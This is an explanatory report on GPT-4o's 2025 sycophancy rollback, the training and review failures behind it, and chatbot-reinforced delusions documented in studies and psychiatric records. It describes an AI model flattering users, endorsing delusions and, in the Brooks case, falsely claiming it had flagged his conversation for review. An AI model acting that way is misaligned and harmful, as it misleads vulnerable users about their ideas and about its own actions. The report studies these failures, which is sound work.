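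The rollback began on Monday and took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it switched versions. On the afternoon of Tuesday, 29 April, Altman wrote that free users had the older version back and that paying users should get it later that day. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* confirmed that everyone had the older version by late Tuesday.

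### How flattery won in training

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was a short post on the Tuesday. In it, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison called the post "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, published on 2 May, which reminded him of the postmortems engineers write after an outage.

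According to the second account, the update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately. They made better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Together, though, the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

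An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone intending to reward flattery. A user submits a poor business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter the user. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal, which reflects what users enjoy, scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total, the honest answer gets 0.76 and the flattering one 0.58, so training favours honesty. If its share falls to 40% and the scores on each signal stay the same, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.74, so training favours flattery. OpenAI's posts do not give the real weights or explain what the main signal measured.

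Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on the thumbs ratings for the first time, as it had been collecting them for a couple of years. The first account suggests it wasn't, because it describes OpenAI as already using such ratings to teach its models. The "additional" signal may have been a heavier use of data already in use. The explanation Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, fits either reading. Willison had also suspected the memory feature. OpenAI found that it made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

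### What each review stage saw

| Stage | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use in a small group of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
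| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI did not measure sycophancy at any stage of the launch process. Its safety evaluations were mostly about people trying to misuse the model, and wanting praise for a business plan is not misuse. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, a chatbot's tendency to copy the user's manner, but had not yet made that work part of the process.

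The A/B test favoured the flattering version, known internally as HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidates and chose the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety to test on users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the ChatGPT team considered the return rate an important measure of success.

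OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before. In August 2024, its *Model Release Notes* announced a GPT-4o update that users "tend to prefer" and said the company would have liked to describe exactly how the answers differed but was still researching how to measure that.

Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, offered a plausible reason why the test misled OpenAI. Piper compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original Coca-Cola in taste tests and then failed with the public. A flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but people hate constant flattery. Alternatively, the people who complained online may have been unlike the average user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, but less vocal users may have felt differently.

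Accounts of the expert testing differ. OpenAI says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH had felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, though the Times does not date the channel. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem among themselves without recording it in the formal review. If the employees are right, someone at OpenAI had identified the fault before the release and the weekend of complaints that followed.

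OpenAI then launched the update because its metrics were good, despite the testers' unease. A week later, it called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy before the launch is harder to excuse than the decision itself, because the company had foreseen the problem. It had already written in its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, that the assistant should not flatter users or "agree with them all the time". *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) notes that members of the Model Behavior team told The Verge in February 2025 that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise". Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

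### The version that came back

OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced in both of its accounts, without mentioning that users had been complaining about that model too. The restored model was the 27 March version, known internally as GG, which OpenAI had announced as more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative".

On 22 April, two days before HH began to reach users, Crouse wrote that the March update had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The article drew on Ars Technica's reporting and mentioned Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes about a chatbot that was relentlessly chipper and wouldn't push back on users' worst ideas. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* quoted an 18 April post on X that called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met".

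Altman had blamed the last couple of updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. They report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had improved the model's maths, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore returned to a model that Altman had just called too sycophantic, with a revised system prompt as a partial fix.

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked whether the rollback had solved the problem. The best evidence came in August, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the next major model, which compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o. On a fixed set of prompts chosen to elicit sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5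 for free users and 75% less common for paying users, so the GPT-4o still in use months after the rollback was sycophantic three to four times as often as GPT-5. The system card has no score for HH, so it doesn't show how much the rollback reduced sycophancy.

An outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudo-scientific ideas, and research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies over 20 turns. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much sycophancy, escalation and other harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, though GPT-5 was still sycophantic nearly once a turn. The audit was small, with 14 scenarios for each model, and its graders agreed with each other only moderately.

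On 7 August 2025, 100 days after the rollback finished, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that 27% of posts on the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT in the week after the launch complained about GPT-5, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. At least three in ten of those complaints involved emotional support or attachment. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back as an option after the backlash, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

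### What the three days measure

| Counted from | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the April release, 24 April | Altman's post, 27 April | 3 days |
| Start of the April release | Older version back for everyone, 29 April | 5 days |
| Start of the April release | OpenAI links the fault to mental health, 2 May | 8 days |
| Release of the March version, 27 March | Complaint on X, 18 April | 22 days |
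| Release of the March version | Altman's post | 31 days |
| Release of the March version | GPT-5 becomes the default, 7 August | 133 days |

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* counts four days from the end of the release to the rollback. However the days are counted, OpenAI dealt with the April version quickly. Hundreds of millions of people received it within two days and could compare it with the chatbot they had used earlier that week. Some of its replies were absurd enough to be funny, so people shared them. The March version was less extreme, and a month passed before Altman acknowledged the problem. He apparently did so only because the next version was worse.

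The three days are also how long it took to recognise that the update was irritating. Altman's post called its personality annoying. On 29 April OpenAI wrote that sycophantic conversations could be unsettling and cause distress. On 1 May Willison warned in Fortune (2025) that people might make important decisions on advice "really just meant to make them feel good about themselves". OpenAI's account of 2 May was the first of these to describe a possible safety problem, with risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and impulsive action.

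The people who complained were mostly those who noticed the flattery and disliked it. Users who believed ChatGPT's praise had little reason to post screenshots of it. The rollback also did not end the trouble for users whose delusions the chatbot was encouraging that spring. Some of them had been writing to Altman since March.

The lag may be longer if measured from the release of GPT-4o itself, in May 2024. Dai and colleagues found that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to rise almost as soon as that model came out. They designed a statistical monitor and ran it on the old posts as if in real time. It would have flagged the growth in therapy posts on 29 October 2024, almost six months before Altman's post.

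The researchers chose which topic to monitor after they knew what had happened, and the monitor never raised an alert when it used categories learned from the first months of posts. A rise in therapy posts is also not in itself evidence of harm, since a fifth of them described a positive effect on the user's life. From the alert, OpenAI would have learned that more people were confiding in the chatbot, but not that it flattered them. That would still have been a good reason to test for flattery. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

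### The promised changes to the launch process

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

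OpenAI did add the sycophancy tests. For GPT-5, it also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal to discourage flattery during training. In October 2025 it added tests of emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. By 2026 it was also estimating before a launch how often a new model would break its rules in realistic conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* warns that these estimates are imperfect, partly because what users ask changes over time, but reports that earlier research could predict very large increases in rule-breaking.

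Monitoring after release caught a different fault in June 2025. OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it because automated tools had detected a rise in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Such flags presumably mark forbidden material, so ordinary flattery would not trigger them.

OpenAI has since listed known limitations in some release notes but not others. The notes for a voice update in June 2025 listed several, such as unexpected variations in tone. The notes for changes to the standard chat model in February and March 2026 described improvements in style and tone but listed no limitations.

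OpenAI's most important promise was to stop a launch on the testers' judgement even when the numbers look good. It is also the hardest promise to check from outside, because a version that OpenAI never released would normally leave no public trace. Commercial pressure to launch continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

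## Delusions reinforced by ChatGPT: from a 2023 forecast to acknowledgement in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a ChatGPT update in response to users who found the chatbot's flattery irritating. Other users believed what the chatbot told them, including that they had made historic discoveries or could talk to spirits. OpenAI did not admit until August 2025 that the chatbot had missed signs of delusion.

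A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. A chatbot reinforces one by confirming it or adding to it. The press calls the result "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Psychosis usually involves other symptoms, such as hallucinations and disorganised speech.

### A psychiatrist's forecast

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor of psychiatry in Denmark, tried ChatGPT after its release on 30 November 2022. His gut feeling was that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, and he said so in a Schizophrenia Bulletin editorial in August 2023. He had no cases, so this was a forecast.

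Since then, many chatbot users and especially their relatives have written to Østergaard with accounts supporting his concern, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. The university does not date the letters. Any that arrived in 2023 or 2024 would be earlier than the first warnings on public record. By July 2025 he thought the evidence had changed enough for a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (Østergaard, 2025). The journal accepted it nine days before OpenAI's admission.

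Some OpenAI staff had worried about vulnerable users even earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested the company's language model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger said that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

Neither forecast covered how often the harm would occur or which version of the model would cause it. But both identified a group of people at risk, and a tester could have posed as one of them at any time from 2023.

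### The emails of March 2025

In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a burst of puzzling emails. The senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said this put a new kind of behaviour "on our radar".

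These emails are the first warning with a known date. They were easy to misread because the writers were delighted with the product, whereas Deepa Gupta had told Microsoft that its chatbot was rude.

The emails suggest that the behaviour began before the version known as GG. That version reached users only on 27 March, so most of the people who sent the emails had probably been talking to an earlier one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries blame a series of updates in early 2025 for making ChatGPT act like a friend and confidant.

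Their investigation eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and a young mother in Maine that she could speak to spirits in another dimension. Time (2025) links to several press reports that made such cases public, including one in Rolling Stone about spiritual delusions and one in the New York Times on 13 June.

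### What OpenAI's investigators were looking for

OpenAI had a team that searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. The team did not yet search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

The team was looking for people misusing ChatGPT, and a user with a delusion is usually doing nothing wrong. The product team's figures were no more useful for finding the problem, since someone who came back every day to work on an imaginary discovery would have improved the return rate.

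Awareness inside the company grew over the spring. In June Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave a presentation on protecting vulnerable users. Afterwards, some employees told him about the difficult experiences of their relatives and friends.

### Allan Brooks and the support desk

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter in Toronto with no history of mental illness, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for things like weight-loss tips. According to NPR (2026), he asked it a question about pi in May 2025, and the conversation turned to the nature of mathematics and reality. ChatGPT told him that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. When he asked whether the discovery was real, it reassured him, more than fifty times according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. He recovered after about three weeks,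 with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the whole exchange, which ran to more than a million words. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that after Brooks realised the chatbot had been feeding his delusions, it told him that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI and had submitted "multiple critical flags", though it could do neither. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he found the claim convincing enough to ask the company whether it was true. A user who believed it might see no need to report the problem.

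Brooks repeatedly reported the psychological harm to OpenAI's support staff and sent them excerpts. Most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, such as advice on personalisation settings, and the staff did not escalate the case to the safety team. Brooks was probably writing to them by June, more than a month before the company's admission.

OpenAI also had software that could have flagged the problem. Futurism reported that Adler ran the company's own classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories, on Brooks's chats. The classifiers could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating him, but Adler told Nolan that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

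### The study with MIT

By then OpenAI had studied its users' emotional well-being once, with the MIT Media Lab. The launch of a more humanlike voice feature prompted the research. Early outside testers of the feature had told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when testing ended.

Half of the research was a trial in which Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. After allowing for each person's initial scores, they found that by the end, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT were on average lonelier, socialised less with other people, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and used it more compulsively.

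However, the participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the average changes over the month came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the holidays.

For the other half of the joint research, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed users in November 2024. Of the 4,076 responses, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice feature on at least one day. They were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. Most conversations contained little emotion, and a small group of users accounted for much of the emotional use. OpenAI's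 *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the joint summary of 21 March, warned that averages for the whole platform might hide effects on so few people.

The trial could hardly have detected a case like Brooks's. It did not measure delusions, and its participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with a maximum of about 28. Brooks spent some 300 hours on his conversation over three weeks to a month, or at least ten hours a day.

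The study connected heavy use with worse outcomes, and the safety researchers proposed encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team. According to three employees, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI dropped the break reminders for months. The criticism had some merit, but a reminder is easy to add and mostly harmless, so the company did not need strong evidence to try one.

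OpenAI introduced the reminders on 4 August, 136 days after the summary came out. Users saw a pop-up with a question about whether it was a good time for a break and a button marked "Keep chatting". It is unclear how much this would have helped someone with a delusion, such as the belief that he had to save the internet.

### The admission of August 2025

OpenAI admitted in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the post that announced the reminders, that there had been rare instances where GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Landymore noted that the company had been sending the press the same standard reply about such cases for over a month before the post.

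OpenAI had come close to an acknowledgement earlier, when Rolling Stone asked it about Alex Taylor, a man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders. Police shot him dead on 25 April after he had come to believe that the company had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it was working to reduce ways the chatbot "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior", which conceded only that this was possible. Psychiatric Times (2025) dates an admission to July, which would shorten the lag by five weeks at most. The August post is the safer choice for dating the acknowledgement because OpenAI published it under its own name and explicitly mentioned delusion. In that post, the company admitted only that the model had failed to recognise delusions, a milder fault than encouraging them.

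| Counted from | To the admission, 4 August 2025 | To OpenAI's first estimates, 27 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 2 years 8 months | almost 2 years 11 months |
| Østergaard's forecast, August 2023 | about 2 years | just over 2 years |
| Release of GPT-4o, May 2024 | about 15 months | about 17 months |
| Emails to executives, March 2025 | 4 to 5 months | about 7 months |
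| New York Times report, 13 June 2025 | 52 days | 136 days |

The first warning is the best starting point for judging how OpenAI responded, and it gives a lag of four to five months. The recognition lag is measured from a release, and is 15 months if the behaviour began with GPT-4o or 2 years 8 months if it began earlier. Later tests suggest that earlier models also showed the behaviour, in a weaker form.

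### How a conversation reinforces a delusion

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose relatives reported it. The logs held 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message for 28 behaviours, such as a user voicing a delusion or the chatbot claiming to be conscious. The researchers checked a sample of 560 labels and found 78% correct.

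The chatbot was sycophantic in more than 70% of its messages. It often rephrased and extended the user's statements, then added that the idea was unique and had grand implications. When one user wondered whether AI might not be sentient because it cannot feel stillness, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle" for research and philosophy. It attributed this sort of importance to the user or the user's ideas in more than a third of its messages.

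The user can then build on the inflated version in the next message. As with Bing's quarrels, each exaggeration also influences the chatbot's later replies, so after a few hundred messages the conversation may contain little that would prompt the chatbot to object.

Romantic attachment seems to prolong these conversations. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, the conversation went on for more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Moore and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may write more messages of every kind.

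The chatbot was also unreliable when a conversation became dangerous. Users voiced violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged or assisted them, 17% and 33%. It discouraged them in about 17% of cases.

The logs show what happened in bad cases but not how common those cases are, because the participants were volunteers who believed they had been harmed, and the researchers left out logs without evidence of delusion. Other heavy users may have received just as much flattery without becoming delusional, but checking this would require their logs.

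It also remains unclear whether the chatbot causes the illness. It might trigger a delusion, amplify one that is already forming, or merely become part of its content, as radios and television did for earlier patients. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review from June 2026, concludes that no reported case has established causation. Another review, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion mattered little until somebody had tested for one.

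### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first figures for the whole platform on 27 October. In a given week, about 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 of 800 million, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also reported that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap.

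To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing such conversations, had outside clinicians review them, and used a detection system to flag conversations that matched. The company warned that the estimates could change substantially as its methods improved.

Rare conditions are hard to count this way. Suppose, hypothetically, that one user in 10,000 is in a psychotic crisis and that a detector correctly classifies 99.9% of both ill and well users. Among a million users, it will flag nearly all of the 100 who are ill but also about 1,000 who are well, giving a rate of 0.11% when the true rate is 0.01%. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and said it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. A detector can also miss people who express themselves indirectly, so the true figure may be higher or lower than 0.07%.

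Even an exact count would not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People develop psychosis and mania without chatbots, and a service with 800 million users will include many such people. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who did not use it, or follow the same people over time. OpenAI's figure includes no such comparison. It also dates from after the release of GPT-5 in August, so it is weak evidence about the previous spring, when GPT-4o was the default model.

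The weekly rate may understate how many people are affected, because different people can be in crisis in different weeks. Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI was understating the risk, pointing to studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range describes vulnerability, so it does not contradict the 0.07%. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's more general caution that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

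OpenAI had stored the conversations all along, but it had lacked a definition of the problem and a reason to look for it. By March it had a reason to look.

### The remedy came in stages

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model three days after the admission. It flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media judged it safer than GPT-4o, though it still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

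Judging by OpenAI's own figures, this first version appears to have been only a partial remedy. In early October the company updated GPT-5 after working with more than 170 clinicians. On over 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, an automated test rated 92% of the updated model's answers as complying with OpenAI's rules, against 27% for the August version. The company had picked conversations likely to cause failures, so the August version would have done much better on ordinary ones.

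Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, judging that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations of this kind. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so part of the gap may reflect different opinions about what a good answer is.

According to *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, OpenAI tried a compromise while GPT-4o remained available by sending sensitive GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5. Users disliked that too. The full remedy for the people most attached to GPT-4o came only when OpenAI retired it in February 2026, about eleven months after the emails to Altman and 21 months after the model's release.

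### Newer models on the old conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the Stanford logs to test whether other models would do better in the same situations. It took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the users, mostly about 20 messages long. A model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another language model then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours linked to delusions. For the user's next message, the model again received the original transcript, without its own earlier replies.

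The table gives the results for one group of behaviours, including endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient and pretending to have abilities the chatbot lacks.

| Source of the replies | Rate of delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 86% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% |
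| GPT-5.4 mini | 11% |

These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers chose passages that showed the behaviour. That choice also explains part of the gap between the original chatbots, which were mostly GPT-4o, and GPT-4o when retested. A model asked to redo its worst replies will do better on some of them by chance.

GPT-4 Turbo came before GPT-4o, and its 32% result is the best reason to count the lag from before May 2024. The behaviour already existed, and GPT-4o made it more common. The test doesn't cover the first ChatGPT model of 2022, so it can't show whether the behaviour dates from the product's release.

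OpenAI's models improved considerably after GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 discouraged violence and self-harm in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% for the original chatbots. Progress elsewhere was uneven, and larger or newer models were not reliably safer. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed more affection and attachment than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27% against 14%). 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a separate test that produced a broadly similar ranking. Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the user down.

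Long conversations were still a weakness. When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages before the test passages, the rate of failure to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. Brooks's conversation was much longer. The test also left out ChatGPT's memory feature, which may be another reason GPT-4o did better in the test than with real users.

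## What psychiatric records show about when cases began

The emails that reached Altman in March 2025 are the first dated warning about delusions on the public record, but some patients may have described the same experience to a doctor much earlier. A clinician could have noted in 2023 that a patient believed ChatGPT was sending coded messages, without having heard of "AI psychosis". Researchers can find and date such notes years later by searching for "ChatGPT".

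Two groups, one in Nashville and one in Denmark, have published searches of psychiatric records. Both found patients who seemed to have got worse while using chatbots, and some of the Nashville cases came before the release of GPT-4o.

### The Vanderbilt search

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville examined patient records because more patients were arriving with delusions involving AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The resulting study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), covers 215,712 people who received mental health care there. It uses notes from 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, to 15 April 2026.

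The researchers first extracted notes containing AI-related words and kept only patients with a recorded diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. Two of them then read the notes, discarded accidental matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups.

| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis worsened by chatbot use | 28 | 17 | 27.5 |
| Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 | 36.5 |
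| Harmless chatbot use | 17 | 3 | 29 |

The two readers agreed on 86% of classifications, and a third researcher settled the rest. Some patients in the second group may have been using chatbots without anyone asking them about it.

The first group makes up 0.013% of all patients, or about one in 7,700. Bergson and colleagues write that this figure converges with OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users, but the two are hardly comparable. Vanderbilt looked at psychiatric patients over 40 months and counted only those whose illness a chatbot seemed to have worsened.

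Seventeen of the 28 were psychotic for the first time, but most already had a psychiatric history, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Clinicians may also question new patients and their families more closely about recent months than they would someone with long-standing schizophrenia. That can't fully explain the share of first episodes, because closer questioning should also turn up harmless use, and only three of the 17 patients whose use was harmless were in a first episode.

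The researchers also judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and become the object of the delusion in six. Only three were "catalyst" cases, in which it set off symptoms in a previously healthy person. A researcher who helped write the rating scheme told Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that catalyst cases are "very hard to prove". A fourth category covers chatbots that help to develop a harmful story over time, and the researchers found no such case at Vanderbilt. The Gazette's example was a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. That was before ChatGPT's release, and a search starting in December 2022 cannot find cases that early.

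### Four cases before GPT-4o and 24 after

Vanderbilt staff documented four of the 28 cases before GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and 24 after. The first period lasted about 17 months and the second about 23, so the monthly rate rose to between four and five times its earlier level, from roughly 0.2 cases to 1.0.

The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. At a constant rate, about 12 of the 28 cases would have fallen in the first period, and the probability of four or fewer is roughly one in a thousand. The size of the increase is much less certain, because a hospital that recorded four cases might by chance have recorded two or seven.

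Bergson and colleagues note that the increase coincided with GPT-4o's documented sycophancy, and say their design cannot establish causation. Other evidence suggests that GPT-4o reinforced delusions more than the models before and after it. But by then more people were using chatbots, clinicians were more alert to the problem, and the vocabulary in their notes had changed. Each of these changes would have raised the count even if GPT-4o had been no worse than its predecessors.

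ChatGPT attracted 100 million users within about two months of its release. It had about 400 million weekly users by early 2025 and 800 million that autumn. These worldwide figures were counted in different ways, so they are only a rough guide to chatbot use in Nashville. But if four or five times as many Vanderbilt patients used chatbots in the second period, that would account for the rise without any change in the risk to each user.

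Clinicians' growing alertness is harder to measure, but there are signs of it. One Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). If all seven are among the 28, one clinician accounts for a quarter of the cases at a very large medical centre. A clinician who has seen several such patients will probably ask the next one about chatbots. According to University of Michigan Health's *AI and psychosis*, a psychiatrist there named Taylor had not yet treated such a case but had begun asking patients about chatbots after hearing of other cases.

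Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that in some cases the family mentioned the patient's AI use. Families were more likely to bring it up once newspapers had written about the problem. Clinicians still did not routinely ask about AI use in 2026. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August of that year, found no validated screening questions and no standard way to record patients' AI use. A month later, *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* proposed topics for clinicians to cover.

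The search finds a note only if the writer used one of its keywords. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, gives "ChatGPT" and "AI" as examples. In early 2023 a nurse might have written "a computer program" or "an app", and the search would have missed the patient. GPT-4o can be responsible only for cases in people who were using it, and the notes identify even the product in only 15 of the 28 cases, where the matching word was "ChatGPT".

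If twice as many patients used chatbots and clinicians became twice as likely to record that use, the number of recorded cases would quadruple.

The study's data would allow a better test. More users, more questions and a changing vocabulary should also have increased the number of notes about harmless chatbot use. If those notes rose as steeply as the harmful cases, GPT-4o would explain little of the increase, but the paper compares the periods before and after May 2024 only for the harmful group. Monthly counts would also help. If GPT-4o was the cause, cases should have fallen after GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025, about eight months before the search ended, whereas publicity would have kept increasing them. GPT-4o probably contributed to the rise, given the other evidence, but the published Vanderbilt figures could look much the same if it hadn't.

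### The Danish records

Publicity had less chance to affect the Danish study, because its notes stop on 12 June 2025, the day before the New York Times reported on ChatGPT and delusions. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard published the study as a preprint that November, titled *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*. They searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. The notes start in September 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release.

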